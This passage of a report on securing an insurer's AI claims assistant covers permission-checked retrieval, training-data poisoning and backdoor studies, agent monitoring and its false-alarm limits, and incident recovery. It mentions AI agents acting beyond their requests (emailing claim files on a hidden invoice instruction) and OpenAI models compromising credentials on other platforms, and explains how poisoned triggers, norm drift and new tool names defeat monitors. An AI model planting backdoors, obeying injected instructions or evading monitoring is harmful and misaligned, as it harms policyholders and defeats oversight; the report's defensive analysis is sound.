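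Vectors can also reveal the text they were made from. In one study that Liu and colleagues describe, a program reconstructed text from vectors, and the result scored 83 out of 100 for similarity to the original. Encrypting the vectors reduced the score to 12.

Every later copy needs its own protection. Limits on outgoing connections do not protect copies on the supplier's servers, because the insurer has to allow that connection. The log may be the most sensitive store, since it collects passages from many claims in a place designed for engineers. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposal for governing companies' AI systems, lists the minimum evidence to keep about each search: the query, who made it, the document numbers and versions, and the reason for allowing or refusing access. If the insurer logs document numbers instead of passages, an investigator can still look up what the handler saw, as long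 as the claim file exists.

Retention limits must also cover copies of the data, including those in indexes. Liu and colleagues cite research showing that some indexes only mark a passage as deleted, so an attacker who gets into the index can reconstruct the passage until someone rebuilds the index. In a test on clinical notes, the attack barely worked even without a defence, because the reconstruction program handled medical language badly. A better program would remove that protection.

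### Checking the asker's rights during the search

Access rules limit who can see the data the insurer has decided to keep. To apply these rules, the assistant sends the handler's identity with her question. The search service checks the claims system for which files she may open, searches only those, and adds only passages from them to the prompt. If the insurer withdraws her access to a file, the assistant will no longer find it for her, provided the service checks current permissions rather than an old copy.

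*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) tested permission checks on an assistant's memory, which stores material from earlier sessions. When the search ignored permissions, 82% of 100,000 prompts contained something the user had no right to see. When it checked permissions before ranking the results, none of 200,000 prompts did. The search with the check also found more of the material the user was entitled to see, presumably because forbidden items no longer took up space in the results.

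A system can also search everything and then discard what the user may not see. In the same test, this leaked nothing and found just as much permitted material. But in each search, only eight irrelevant items could take up any of the 20 places in the results. In an archive of 200,000 files, the top 20 results could all be forbidden, and the handler would get no answer even if she were allowed to read the 21st.

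Ordinary software should decide who can receive data, because language models are unreliable at it. *ARBITER* (2025) used a language model to filter requests by the user's role and reached 85% accuracy on synthetic data, which would mean about 150 wrong decisions per 1,000 requests. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) found that models that leak less tend to refuse too much, while models that answer more freely risk breaking access rules. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) argues against trusting a model to decide who should receive a document. It describes a checkpoint that never reads the request, so a cleverly worded prompt cannot change the outcome.

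Questions to a database need finer checks than questions about documents. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) suggests separate checks on the person or company in question, the area of the business, and the individual fields, all made before the system offers the user a choice of names. If a claims handler asks about "Mr Khan's claim" and six policyholders are called Khan, a list of all six would reveal who has made a claim.

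Some restrictions have to apply within a file. An insurance clerk who sends out payments may need to know that a claim is approved but not what illness the claimant has. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review, argues that an identity check before the search is not enough, because it is hard to control what a model does with text once it has it. An experiment by Liu and colleagues supports this. When they blocked a model from copying the wording of protected documents, long copied passages fell to zero, but an attacker who could ask three questions still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts. The insurer should therefore remove the diagnosis before the passage reaches the model.

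Checking access rights does not stop a claims handler from looking up his neighbour, because he is allowed to open any claim. *AGL-1* proposes that the system also check the purpose of each request. A practical version would let the assistant open only the claims assigned to the handler, unless he presses a button to say he is covering for a colleague. He could misuse the button, but doing so would leave a record.

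### Permissions that nobody has tidied up

Checking permissions during the search preserves them as they were originally set, including any set by mistake. Suppose a manager made a folder of confidential settlements readable by all staff during an office move in 2018 and never changed it back. The mistake has caused no trouble because nobody knew where the folder was.

The effort of looking through files had limited how much a handler could see, though nobody had written it down as a control. A handler who opened 20 files every working day would need about 40 years to get through 200,000. The assistant removes that effort, so even an innocent question about how settlements work could bring up passages from a folder the handler does not know exists.

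*AGL-1* warns that searching by meaning may bring up sensitive information that people would not have seen through the usual applications. This risk follows from how such a search works. Before connecting the assistant, an insurer can find out how many forgotten folders it has by listing every folder that all staff can open. The owners named in the inventory then review these folders, starting with those that contain medical or financial data, and the assistant gets access only to the ones they approve.

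### Why training data is hard to withdraw

The insurer can remove a file from a search index by rebuilding the index. It has no equivalent way to remove a file from a model trained on it. Training adjusts billions of parameters, the numbers that determine a model's output, a little at a time over a vast amount of text. No single parameter holds the claimant's medical report, but the model may be able to repeat parts of it.

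Retraining the model without the report removes it for certain, but can cost as much as the original training. If the insurer only fine-tuned a model, meaning that it trained a finished model further on its own files, it can repeat that cheaper step from the original model. It cannot make its supplier retrain the original model.

Machine unlearning is an attempt to avoid the expense by adjusting a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) concludes that selective forgetting is possible, but that most methods trade practicality, completeness and robustness against one another. It lists guarantees of forgetting among the unsolved problems.

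A model can stop giving an answer without having lost the information behind it. Researchers have therefore begun to build tests that try to recover supposedly deleted information, such as *REBEL* (2026) and *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026). A failed recovery attempt is weak evidence of deletion, because a better method may later succeed.

Keeping claim files out of training from the start is much safer. The insurer loses little by doing so, because the assistant can look up a claim in the index without being trained on it. The main danger is that an engineer later reuses the logs to improve the assistant. The software that prepares training sets would prevent this if it checked for a classification label that forbids training, as long as the label is copied along with the logs.

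### Poisoned training data

Someone can also plant harmful documents in a model's training data to change how it behaves, which is called data poisoning. The change may be a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger, such as a particular phrase, is present. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal a backdoor because the testers do not know the trigger.

Developers had some reason to think that large training sets protected them, because an attacker who needed to control 0.1% of the data would need an enormous amount of text to poison a large model. In October 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute challenged this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and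 added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that trained the model to produce gibberish after a trigger.

A hundred poisoned documents were not enough to implant a backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size tested. For the largest model, the 250 made up 0.00016% of the training text. In fine-tuning, increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also made little difference to the attack's success.

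Anthropic describes these as simple backdoors with low-stakes effects, such as making a model produce gibberish. A more complicated behaviour might take more documents to teach. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In one of their experiments, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor.

Two studies in 2026 tested whether backdoors from poisoned data survive later training, and their results differed on the effect of model size. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, then turned them into agents using only clean data. With the more effective kind of trigger, the agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 13.1% of requests for the smallest model and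 92.7% for the largest. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues planted a preference for one company over its rival in models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. After instruction tuning on clean data, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. The two studies differ in the behaviour they planted, the later training and how they measured success, and it is unclear which difference explains their conflicting results. Both used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

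Graf and colleagues also simulated planting text on public web pages to see how easily it gets into training data. They followed the text through the copying and filtering that developers use. About 0.13% of pages would have carried it into the final data. An attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages to get 250 documents in, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated tools.

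These results weaken one recommendation in the joint guidance. Five months before the October study, the NSA and its partners suggested adding more clean data to "outnumber" a few poisoned samples. Souly and colleagues found that more than 20 times as much clean data did not protect the larger models. The guidance's advice to choose data sources carefully is sounder.

The insurer cannot inspect the text that its supplier used for training, but it can control its own fine-tuning. Policyholders, garages and fraudsters wrote much of the text in its 200,000 claim files, so training on all of them would let outsiders supply training data, and the size of the archive would offer little protection. The insurer should record who wrote each document and leave out anything from outside the company. For the model it rents, it has to rely on limiting the model's actions. Hu and colleagues reach a similar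 view, because an agent has to act before a planted command can do damage, whatever triggered it.

### What signatures and bills of materials prove

Provenance is a verifiable record of where data or a model came from and who changed it. It limits the harm from secret alterations, such as new bank details in a claim file or a replaced model. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file, and changing even one character gives a different code. A digital signature adds proof that the holder of a particular secret key approved the file. Software can check the hash and signature and refuse any file that fails, but restoring the correct version is a separate step.

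Hashes are effective against one cheap form of data poisoning. Some published data sets are lists of web addresses, and anyone who buys an expired address can change what it delivers. The NSA and its partners report that about $60 could be enough to poison one such data set. If the publisher recorded a hash of every item, anyone who downloads the data can detect a replaced item without knowing what is wrong with it.

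A signature check shows where a file came from and whether it has been altered, but not whether its content is harmless. It assumes that the file was sound when it was signed and that the key is still secret. A developer who unknowingly trained a model on poisoned text would still give it a valid signature. Similarly, a fraudster using a handler's stolen login can change bank details under her name.

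An AI bill of materials is a list of what went into an AI system, including its model, data sets and software. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (Nathanson, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes three pilot projects that tried the idea at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. Many entries in the first version depended on publishers' statements that nobody could verify, and filling in the list by hand was too much work at scale. The second pilot showed that a list of components does not reveal how they combine to create a weakness. Threat models often have the same problem.

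In the third pilot, Nathanson and colleagues replaced much of the paperwork with automated checks on one openly available model. The software blocked a model file in which they had changed a single byte, and another in a format that can run hidden code when the file is loaded. It also checked the model's behaviour for signs of poisoning. They treat those results as a reason to investigate further, not as proof that the model is safe.

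The joint guidance tells buyers to consider demanding a formal certificate that a supplier's data and models are free from known compromised data. Such a certificate again covers only problems that somebody has already found. A bill of materials is more useful when a new problem is discovered. If researchers find next year that a popular data set contained a backdoor, the insurer can check within minutes whether its model used that data set, provided the supplier disclosed its use.

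## Monitoring for harm that no one has described in advance

The insurer's refund cap limits the loss from misuse to £15,000 only if somebody notices the misuse within three days. Permissions, labels and signatures have a similar weakness, because someone who gets around them may leave no obvious sign. Monitoring means recording what people and programs do and searching the records for signs of harm. If nobody has described the attack, the search has to start from something else, such as what normal work looks like or what should never happen.

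### Four kinds of monitoring

| Method | What raises an alert | What it assumes | At the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching known attacks | An event resembles a recorded attack | Somebody has recorded a similar attack | An invoice contains a phrase from a list of malicious prompts |
| Anomaly detection | Behaviour departs from a recorded norm | The norm contains no misuse, and harm looks different from it | A handler who usually opens 20 files a day opens 300 |
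| Rule checking | An event breaks a rule that must always hold | The harm breaks a rule that somebody wrote, and the records are right | A refund has no matching claim |
| Decoys | Someone touches a thing that no honest task needs | Honest work never reaches the decoy, and an intruder cannot recognise it | Someone opens the file of a policyholder who does not exist |

Matching helps with threats that the insurer's team missed but someone else recorded. Records of attacks on AI systems are still limited. In *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026) found 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports in the public AI Vulnerability Database. The larger AI Incident Database covered 1,366 incidents by March 2026, but most of its reports give only basic details, such as a title, a date and the organisation that ran the system.

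Anomaly detection does not require a description of the attack, so in principle it can reveal any kind of unknown threat, including insiders whom the threat model excluded. But it does require a record of normal activity for comparison. If a claims handler was already stealing when the insurer made that record, her thefts were recorded as normal, and the detector may not flag them.

A rule can detect a harm whatever caused it. A check for refunds without claims will catch a dishonest handler or a supplier's faulty update, if either produces such a refund. The most revealing rules compare two independent records. For example, a program could compare the bank's list of payments to policyholders with the insurer's list of approved payments every night. Any payment that appears only on the bank's list went out by a route the insurer did not know about, and the program can find it without knowing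 the route. This check also works after a cap or permission has failed, because it uses separate records. It misses a fraudster who opens a false claim before asking for a refund.

Decoys reveal any person or program that looks around where it has no work to do, however it got in. NIST's handbook on cyber-resilient systems treats deception as useful only against an opponent, but a decoy can also expose an agent that reads far too many files because of a badly written instruction. Decoys do not detect a claims handler who goes straight to his neighbour's claim.

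### What the log should contain

Suppose a handler asks the assistant to summarise a claim, and the assistant also emails claim files to a repair firm. A useful log entry would look like this:

| Field | Example | What an investigator learns |
|---|---|---|
| User | Handler 212, on her usual laptop | Who made the request |
| Agent identity | Claims assistant, session 8841 | Which program acted |
| Prompt | A request to summarise one claim | What the handler wanted |
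| Documents retrieved | The claim form and invoice 3, with their versions | Which text could have influenced the model |
| Tool calls | An email to a repair firm with two files attached | What the assistant tried to do |
| Approvals | None | Whether a person agreed to it |
| Results | Email sent at 14:07 | Whether the action took effect |
| Versions | The model, instructions and permissions in force | What had changed since the last similar request |

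The prompt shows that the handler did not ask for the email. The investigator can open invoice 3 and look for a hidden instruction. If there is none, she can check whether the emails began on the day the supplier replaced the model. If the log showed only the handler's name, the investigator could not tell these explanations apart and would probably investigate only the handler.

*OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) shows how easily this happens. Ten language models searched 51 days of an invented company's records for malicious insiders. In one episode, an employee tricks a colleague over the phone and then logs in to the colleague's account, so the system records the login under the victim's name. All ten models connected the phone call to the login, but eight still classed the victim as suspicious or a likely threat. The two that cleared him detected that the login came from an unfamiliar device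 at a home internet address while his own normal work continued elsewhere. The insurer should therefore record the device as well as the user.

The assistant should not write its own log, because an instruction hidden in an invoice could make it leave something out. A gateway, a program that passes requests between the assistant and its tools, can keep the log instead. *TraceAegis* (2025) uses a gateway to collect each tool's input and output and the order of the calls. This method does not need access to the agent's internal workings, so it suits the insurer, which rents its model.

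The log belongs on a separate system with a different administrator, where the gateway can add entries but not change them. Each entry can also contain a hash of the previous one, so anyone who alters an old entry must recalculate every later hash to hide the change. If the insurer sends the latest hash to its auditor each evening, the auditor can detect even a complete rewrite of earlier days. None of this helps if an administrator switches off the gateway and connects the assistant directly to its tools. The insurer can look for that by comparing the number of emails in the log with the number on the mail server.

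### Twenty harmful actions in a million

Suppose the log records 1,000,000 actions a month, of which 20 are harmful. A detector catches 95% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others.

- True alerts: 20 × 0.95 = 19
- False alerts: 999,980 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000
- Share of alerts that are true: 19 ÷ 5,019 ≈ 0.4%

If each alert takes ten minutes to check, the insurer needs about 836 hours a month, or five full-time employees, to find 19 harmful actions.

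The trouble comes from the base rate, the share of recorded events that are harmful, which is 0.002% here. Catching all 20 harmful actions would add only one true alert, and the share of alerts that are true would still be 0.4%. Reducing false alarms helps much more. For half the alerts to be true, there can be only 19 false ones, a false-alarm rate of 19 ÷ 999,980, or about 0.002%. That is roughly 260 times lower than the detector's 0.5%.

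Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) made this argument about a small computer network. He assumed a million records a day and two break-ins that each affected ten of them, which gives the same base rate. With a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, a detector that caught every break-in would be right in 66% of its alerts, and one that caught 70% would be right in 58%, so again the detection rate mattered little. In published tests, the anomaly detectors' false-alarm rates were at least ten times that rate. The best detectors that matched known attacks came close to it, although their detection rates fell sharply on attacks that were new to them.

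Axelsson's test results are from the 1990s, and he described his assumed probabilities as subjective. The insurer's 20 harmful actions are also an invented figure, since a real company cannot count misuse it has never noticed. But the conclusion would hold even if the number were ten times higher. With 200 harmful actions, the detector would raise 190 true alerts, only 3.7% of the total.

### How rules and decoys avoid most false alarms

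A rule about refunds examines only refunds. Suppose the million actions include 4,000 refunds, 10 of them harmful. The base rate among refunds is then 0.25%, or 125 times the rate among all actions. Suppose also that the rule flags any refund without a matching claim. If six of the harmful refunds have no matching claim, and typing errors make three legitimate refunds appear to have none, the rule raises nine alerts, of which six are correct.

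The rule's false-alarm rate is 3 in 3,990, or about 0.08%. At that rate, checking all million actions would produce about 750 false alerts. The rule does well mainly because it applies only to refunds, a small set of actions in which harm is relatively common. It misses four harmful refunds and every harmful action that isn't a refund. The insurer can catch more by adding rules, but somebody has to think of each one.

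Decoys work best against bulk copying. If the insurer hides 100 invented claims among its 200,000 files and a thief copies 1,500 files at random over three days, the most a cap of 500 a day allows, he has about a 53% chance of copying at least one decoy. With 500 decoys, the chance is about 98%. Real thieves rarely choose at random, so some decoys should look like what a thief would want, such as a large settlement with a famous-sounding name.

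An AI assistant makes decoy files harder to use. If the search index includes an invented back injury claim, legitimate questions about back injuries will retrieve it, and each retrieval will raise a false alarm. The assistant might also cite the invented claim as a precedent. The insurer could keep decoys out of the index, but the decoys would then catch only people who browse the claims system directly.

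A false password avoids this problem. The insurer can place it in a document the assistant can read and raise an alert only when someone tries to log in with it. An honest handler may see the document in her search results, but she has no reason to use the password. Like any decoy, it works only while few people know about it, and whoever set it up can avoid it.

### Whether machine learning can find new attacks

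Rules and decoys cover only the places where somebody put them. Anomaly detection based on machine learning is appealing because it could cover everything else. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), the network security researchers Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson explained why such systems were common in research but rare in practice. They argued that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to those it has seen than at finding new ones. A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and legitimate mail, but an anomaly detector learns only from normal activity and treats anything different as suspect, even though much harmless activity is also new. They added that an anomaly detector reports that something is unusual, whereas the analyst needs to know whether it is harmful.

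If they are right, a trained detector should do well on attacks like those in its training data and badly on others. Many published tests cannot show whether this is true. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations of software that looks for signs of compromise or malfunction in an agent's recorded actions. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and six evaluations included no test on data from a second source.

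Abbasi and colleagues then ran their own tests with two collections of agent sessions. AgentDrift consists of sessions generated by a language model. AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks also used to test CaMeL, supplied recordings of real agents. The table compares some of the results with Flynt's.

| Test | Harm found | False alarms | Were the attacks new to the detector? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple detector, trained and tested on AgentDrift | 77.1% | 19.2% | No, the same generator produced both sets |
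| Same detector, tested on AgentDojo | 22.5% | 22.4% | Yes |
| AlignmentCheck using Llama 3.3, tested on AgentDojo | 90.0% | 17.3% | Not trained on them, but its developer had tried it on AgentDojo |
| AlignmentCheck using Claude Sonnet 5.5, tested on AgentDojo | 88.3% | 3.8% | As above |
| Flynt's ten language models | Both scored culprits | 2.1% to 81.3% of innocent staff | No, the instructions described the behaviours |

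The simple detector uses facts such as which tools the agent called and how long the session was. On AgentDojo it flagged attacked and harmless sessions equally often, so its alerts were useless. The other detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained on AgentDrift did no better. But most of the same designs did well when trained on AgentDojo itself, and one was nearly perfect. That detector used the full text of each session and had mostly learned to recognize the benchmark's wording. Five fixed phrases appeared in 99.6% of the successful attacks and in none of the harmless sessions.

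This failure is close to what Sommer and Paxson predicted, but Abbasi and colleagues cannot tell which difference between AgentDrift and AgentDojo caused it. The two differ in their tools, tasks and definitions of a successful attack, as well as in their attacks.

AlignmentCheck fits the prediction less well. It is a set of instructions from Meta for a language model, which compares each of an agent's actions with the user's request and decides whether the action serves some other goal. It found most of the AgentDojo attacks without training on either collection. Meta's earlier trials on AgentDojo may have contributed to this success. The language model may also have read about prompt injection during its own training, so we can't be sure that the attacks were entirely new to it.

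Comparing an action with its purpose differs from comparing it with past attacks. The first method resembles checking a rule that every action must serve the request, so, like CaMeL, it treats the request as legitimate even when it comes from a dishonest handler.

False alarms remain a problem even for AlignmentCheck. If one session in 1,000 contains a successful attack, the version using Claude would raise about 43 false alerts for every true one, based on its results on AgentDojo. It did worse on AgentDrift, where it wrongly flagged 31.3% of sessions without an attack. Because the results differ so much between the two benchmarks, the insurer could not rely on either figure for its own assistant.

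Detectors also score higher when tested on familiar material. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, trained detectors on labelled attacks and scored them by the probability that they rank an attacked session above a harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. A detector that saw no message content scored 0.898 when the same tasks appeared in training and testing, but 0.640 when the test tasks were new. Even with new tasks, the test attacks were of the same three types as those in training. The harmless sessions also came from eight models, while the attacks all targeted one, so a detector might partly have learned to recognise that model.

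Insider-threat tests have the same weakness. Flynt's models received a definition of each behaviour and searched for three invented employees, two of whom counted towards the main scores. The records also contained hints, such as a field that marked a login address as anomalous. The lowest false-alarm rate was one innocent employee in 48, which would be about eight people at the insurer. The worst model would flag about 325.

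Gelman, Hastings and Kenley (2025), in *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection*, used a more realistic balance, in which only 1% of the synthetic log messages contained insider threats. Claude Sonnet 3.7 detected the threats better than GPT-4o and raised fewer false alarms. But the same Claude model had written the messages, so it may have done better because the threats followed patterns it had generated itself. Abbasi and colleagues found signs of a similar advantage when the monitor used a model from the same family as the one that generated AgentDrift.

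Language models can explain their alerts, which might answer Sommer and Paxson's complaint that a detector reports only what is unusual. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) found that when models correctly identified an attack in system logs, their explanations were fairly accurate. But the models also flagged a great deal of harmless activity, apparently because they reacted to odd file or program names and to high volumes. An analyst would have to reject many false alarms that came with well-written explanations.

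These results support using machine learning to help staff decide what to look at first, but none shows that it can reliably find new kinds of attack at a false-alarm rate the insurer could handle.

### Harm that looks normal, and norms that change

Some misuse does not look unusual. A claims handler opens a neighbour's claim the same way as any other, and a theft spread over several weeks may consist of ordinary steps. In Flynt's simulation, one employee copies files, compresses them into an archive and later moves the archive to cloud storage. The first search examines seven days at a time and requires two suspicious signs before it refers anyone for investigation. If the steps happen in different weeks, each week may fall below that threshold. The models connected the steps once they had the employee's full timeline, but the last record contained a field pointing back to the first day.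 Real logs would lack that field.

Waiting for two signs also misses an employee who does something harmful only once. One of Flynt's culprits does nothing harmful except publish a password by mistake, and the main search never refers him for investigation. The simulation has a separate scan for exposed passwords, which is in effect a rule.

When harm looks the same as honest work in the records, the insurer has to check the records against another source. For example, a supervisor could phone a random 1% of the people who supposedly received refunds. If a handler invents one refund every working day, about 250 a year, the chance of catching at least one within a year is 1 − 0.99<sup>250</sup>, or about 92%. The first catch would take 100 working days on average, so the dwell time, the time between the start of a compromise and its discovery, would still be long. (Ponemon's 67 days measure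 containment, not how long misuse goes unnoticed.) Random checks are less useful for rare events. If only 20 actions in a million are harmful, a 1% sample means reviewing 10,000 actions for an 18% chance of finding any of the 20.

To detect snooping, the system could notify the handler responsible for a claim whenever a colleague opens it. The handler may know at once that the colleague had no reason to open it, which no analysis of the colleague's usual behaviour would reveal.

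An insider can also gradually shift a norm that updates itself. Suppose a detector raises an alert when someone opens 50% more files in a day than their average over the previous month. A handler who normally opens 20 files a day can open 5% more each week without triggering an alert, and after a year she will be opening about 250 a day. Axelsson mentions the danger that an attacker might teach a system to accept his activities as normal. Comparing her with colleagues or with a fixed norm from last year would expose the increase, but it would also flag honest employees whose jobs have changed.

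Sudden changes cause the opposite problem, false alarms. When Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of all the tools from the simple detector, as though every tool were new, its false-alarm rate on AgentDrift rose from 19% to 66%. The rate for a more complex detector, which also followed the order of the calls, rose from 4.5% to 74%. *LumiMAS* (2025), which describes a monitor for groups of cooperating agents, reports a similar effect. About 27% of normal runs raised false alarms after a change to an agent, and about 89% did after a change to a tool.

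The insurer could therefore lose useful monitoring every time it gives the assistant a new tool. Abbasi and colleagues largely fixed the more complex detector's false alarms by hiding some tool names during training, which kept the false alarm rate between 5.3% and 7.0%. But the detector still became worse at telling attacks from harmless sessions. Recording a new norm after each change is simpler, but any misuse under way at the time will become part of that norm.

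### Alerts that nobody reads

A detector can correctly flag harm and still have no effect if staff have stopped paying attention to its alerts. In *Threat hunters think about AI risk differently*, an opinion article for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, McNamara claims that security teams entirely ignore 62% of alerts and that analysts' accuracy drops by 40% after extended shifts. Both figures are too poorly documented to use in planning, because he credits them to "a 2024 survey" without naming it, so readers can't tell who took part or how it measured accuracy.

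Ignoring an alert also does not necessarily mean missing an attack. The insurer's staff would miss about 12 of the 19 true alerts if they ignored 62% of their 5,019 alerts at random, but they might miss none if they could recognise the worthless ones at a glance.

Axelsson's evidence is older but more specific. He knew of no experiments on false alarms in computer security, so he turned to research on operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships. It suggested that most operators have already lost faith in the equipment by the time half its alarms are false. He also cites a 1948 warning that intruders do best to tackle an alarm system while the building is in normal use, because the guards are used to false alarms then and will probably be careless if the intruders set one off by accident.

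The insurer can show its staff only the highest-ranked alerts, up to the number they have time to review. This keeps the workload steady, but the true alerts may rank too low to be shown. Abbasi and colleagues adjusted the thresholds of detectors facing unfamiliar tools to restore the earlier number of alerts. With attacks in 2% of sessions, the more complex detector then found only 12% to 27% of the attacks.

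### Privacy and the log as a target

Monitoring that is good at finding misuse also collects a lot of information about honest employees. Flynt's simulated records include the tone of staff messages because resentment is one of the signs the models check for. A real company that copied this would be using software to assess its employees' moods. Prompts can be just as revealing. If a handler asks the assistant about sick pay and names her illness, the log will contain her diagnosis.

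The law limits how employers may monitor staff. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of an engineer who lost his job after his employer read personal messages on his work account. The Romanian courts had not properly examined whether the company had warned him that it might read them, or whether a less intrusive method would have been enough. British data protection law requires a written assessment before monitoring that is likely to create a high risk for staff, and in Germany the works council, which represents employees, has a say in introducing monitoring technology. The insurer should take legal advice before it starts recording prompts, and tell staff what it records and who can read it.

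Too much monitoring can also backfire. If handlers believe a manager reads everything they type into the approved assistant, some will go back to public chatbots, as they might under a ban.

Removing the content from the log would protect staff and claimants but may make detection worse. In Zavrak's tests with new tasks, detectors scored about 0.64 without the content of tool calls and above 0.89 with it. A monitor like AlignmentCheck could be a compromise, because it needs the user's request and the details of each action but not the documents that the agent reads. The insurer could then log document numbers instead of medical reports. Rule checks and decoys need even less content. For example, a program can look for refunds without claims without reading any prompts.

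The log will still contain enough to attract a thief, and the people who run the monitoring become insiders with unusually wide access. The insurer can separate the record of actions from the text of the prompts, encrypt the text, and require two people to unlock it for a named investigation. It should also delete the text under its retention rules. Every time someone reads the log, the system should record the access in a second log that the reader cannot change.

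## Planning recovery before the cause is known

An alert may show the insurer that refunds are going to the wrong accounts long before anyone finds out why. The cause might be a hidden instruction, a dishonest handler or a supplier's faulty update. Staff can find the right page of the recovery plan sooner if it is organised by what the company has lost rather than by cause, because people usually notice the loss first.

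### Four kinds of loss

Security specialists traditionally distinguish three kinds of loss. In a loss of availability, people cannot use a system or its data. In a loss of integrity, data or software is wrong. In a loss of confidentiality, information has reached someone with no right to it. AI agents introduce a fourth kind, loss of control, in which a program takes actions nobody asked for or does not stop when told to.

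| Loss | What staff notice | First action |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | The assistant does not answer, or claim files are missing | Settle urgent claims by hand |
| Integrity | The assistant quotes terms that no policy contains | Stop relying on its answers |
| Confidentiality | A garage reports that it has received a stranger's medical report | Close the route the report took |
| Control | The assistant sends emails that nobody requested | Take away its access to email and other tools |

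A loss can have dozens of causes, but the first action is the same whatever the cause. If an incident involves several losses, the insurer should start with any that are irreversible and still growing. For example, it should stop claim files from leaving its systems before it repairs the search index.

The cause matters more as recovery goes on. *Guide for Cybersecurity Event Recovery* (Bartock, Cichonski and colleagues, NIST, 2016) warns against starting to restore systems before investigators understand how far an intruder has got, because the intruder may return. The insurer can rely on a plan organised by loss for the first day or two, but somebody still has to investigate the cause.

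### How long a service may be down and how much work may be lost

A recovery time objective is the longest that a service may be down. A recovery point objective is the most recent work that the company is willing to lose, measured as a period of time. The insurer might choose these:

| Service | Recovery time objective | Recovery point objective |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent payments | 4 hours | No lost records |
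| Claim files | 1 day | 1 hour |
| AI assistant | 5 days | 1 day |

The assistant can be down longest because staff can pay urgent claims without it. A nightly backup meets its recovery point objective, since even a failure just before the next backup would lose less than 24 hours of changes. Claim files need a copy every hour, and payment records need a second copy that the system writes at the same time as the first.

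The insurer can set all these figures without naming a threat. But the reasoning about backups holds only if the latest copy is good. If someone changed the data weeks ago and nobody noticed, every hourly copy since then will contain the change. So the insurer also has to decide how far back its copies should go.

### From stopping the assistant to reconnecting it

For an AI system, recovery has eight steps:

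1. Stop or restrict the assistant. A named employee must be able to do this at any hour, without the supplier's help.
2. Revoke its credentials, along with any others it could have found.
3. Preserve evidence by copying the logs, index, instructions and memory before anyone repairs them.
4. Establish what changed by comparing the current system with earlier versions.
5. Restore the affected parts from copies that predate the change.
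6. Verify the result, for example by putting 200 old claims with known outcomes through the assistant.
7. Reconnect the assistant's tools in stages.
8. Notify the people affected. This begins as soon as the insurer knows whom to tell, even if the other steps are unfinished.

Stopping the harm can destroy evidence. Switching off a computer erases its working memory, which may include the instruction that the assistant was following. If money or medical reports are leaving the company, the insurer should switch off the computer and accept that loss. Otherwise, it can disconnect the computer from the network and leave it running until someone has copied its memory.

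After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI deactivated a model, encrypted it and cut off researchers' access to it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms*. Encryption makes a model unusable without destroying it. When OpenAI staff repaired the sandbox's supporting service earlier that month, they treated the problem as an outage and skipped the steps that would have revealed a loss of control.

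NIST's current guidance on responding to incidents, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, April 2025), advises organisations to check backups for signs of compromise before using them. It also advises checking restored systems before putting them back to work, including whether anyone has fixed the root cause. The insurer can do the first check without knowing what happened, but it can't complete the second because it can't confirm that an unknown cause has been fixed.

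Reconnecting the assistant in stages limits the damage from an undiscovered cause. For the first two days it might only search and summarise. It could then draft emails for handlers to send, and after that pay refunds under a cap of £500 a day instead of the usual £5,000. If the original problem is still there, a week of wrongful refunds would cost at most £3,500 rather than £35,000.

### Seven things that need a clean copy

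A clean copy is a stored version of data, software or a model known to predate the compromise. Many companies back up their data but forget the other things that determine what an AI assistant does.

| Item | What a bad change could do | What to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Send a payment to the wrong account | Dated copies of claim files and policy records |
| Search index | Make the assistant quote false terms | Dated copies, or the means to rebuild it |
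| Prompts | Remove the instruction to check a claim before paying it | Every version of the standing instructions, with its author |
| Tool settings | Let the assistant write to any email address | The approved settings for each tool |
| Permissions | Open medical files to all staff | A dated list of who and what may open each store |
| Model version | Change how the assistant reads an invoice | The exact version name and a set of test results |
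| Agent memory | Repeat a planted instruction in later sessions | Dated copies, or permission to erase it |

The instructions and settings take up almost no space, so the insurer can keep every version for years. The assistant's memory is easy to overlook, but if a hidden instruction has made the assistant store a false note, such as "this garage's invoices need no approval", that note will remain after the insurer restores everything else. Erasing the memory removes the false note, but also any useful notes handlers had built up.

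Restoring old permissions unchanged is dangerous because a list from two months ago would give access back to everyone who has left the company since. The insurer should compare the list with the current staff list before restoring it.

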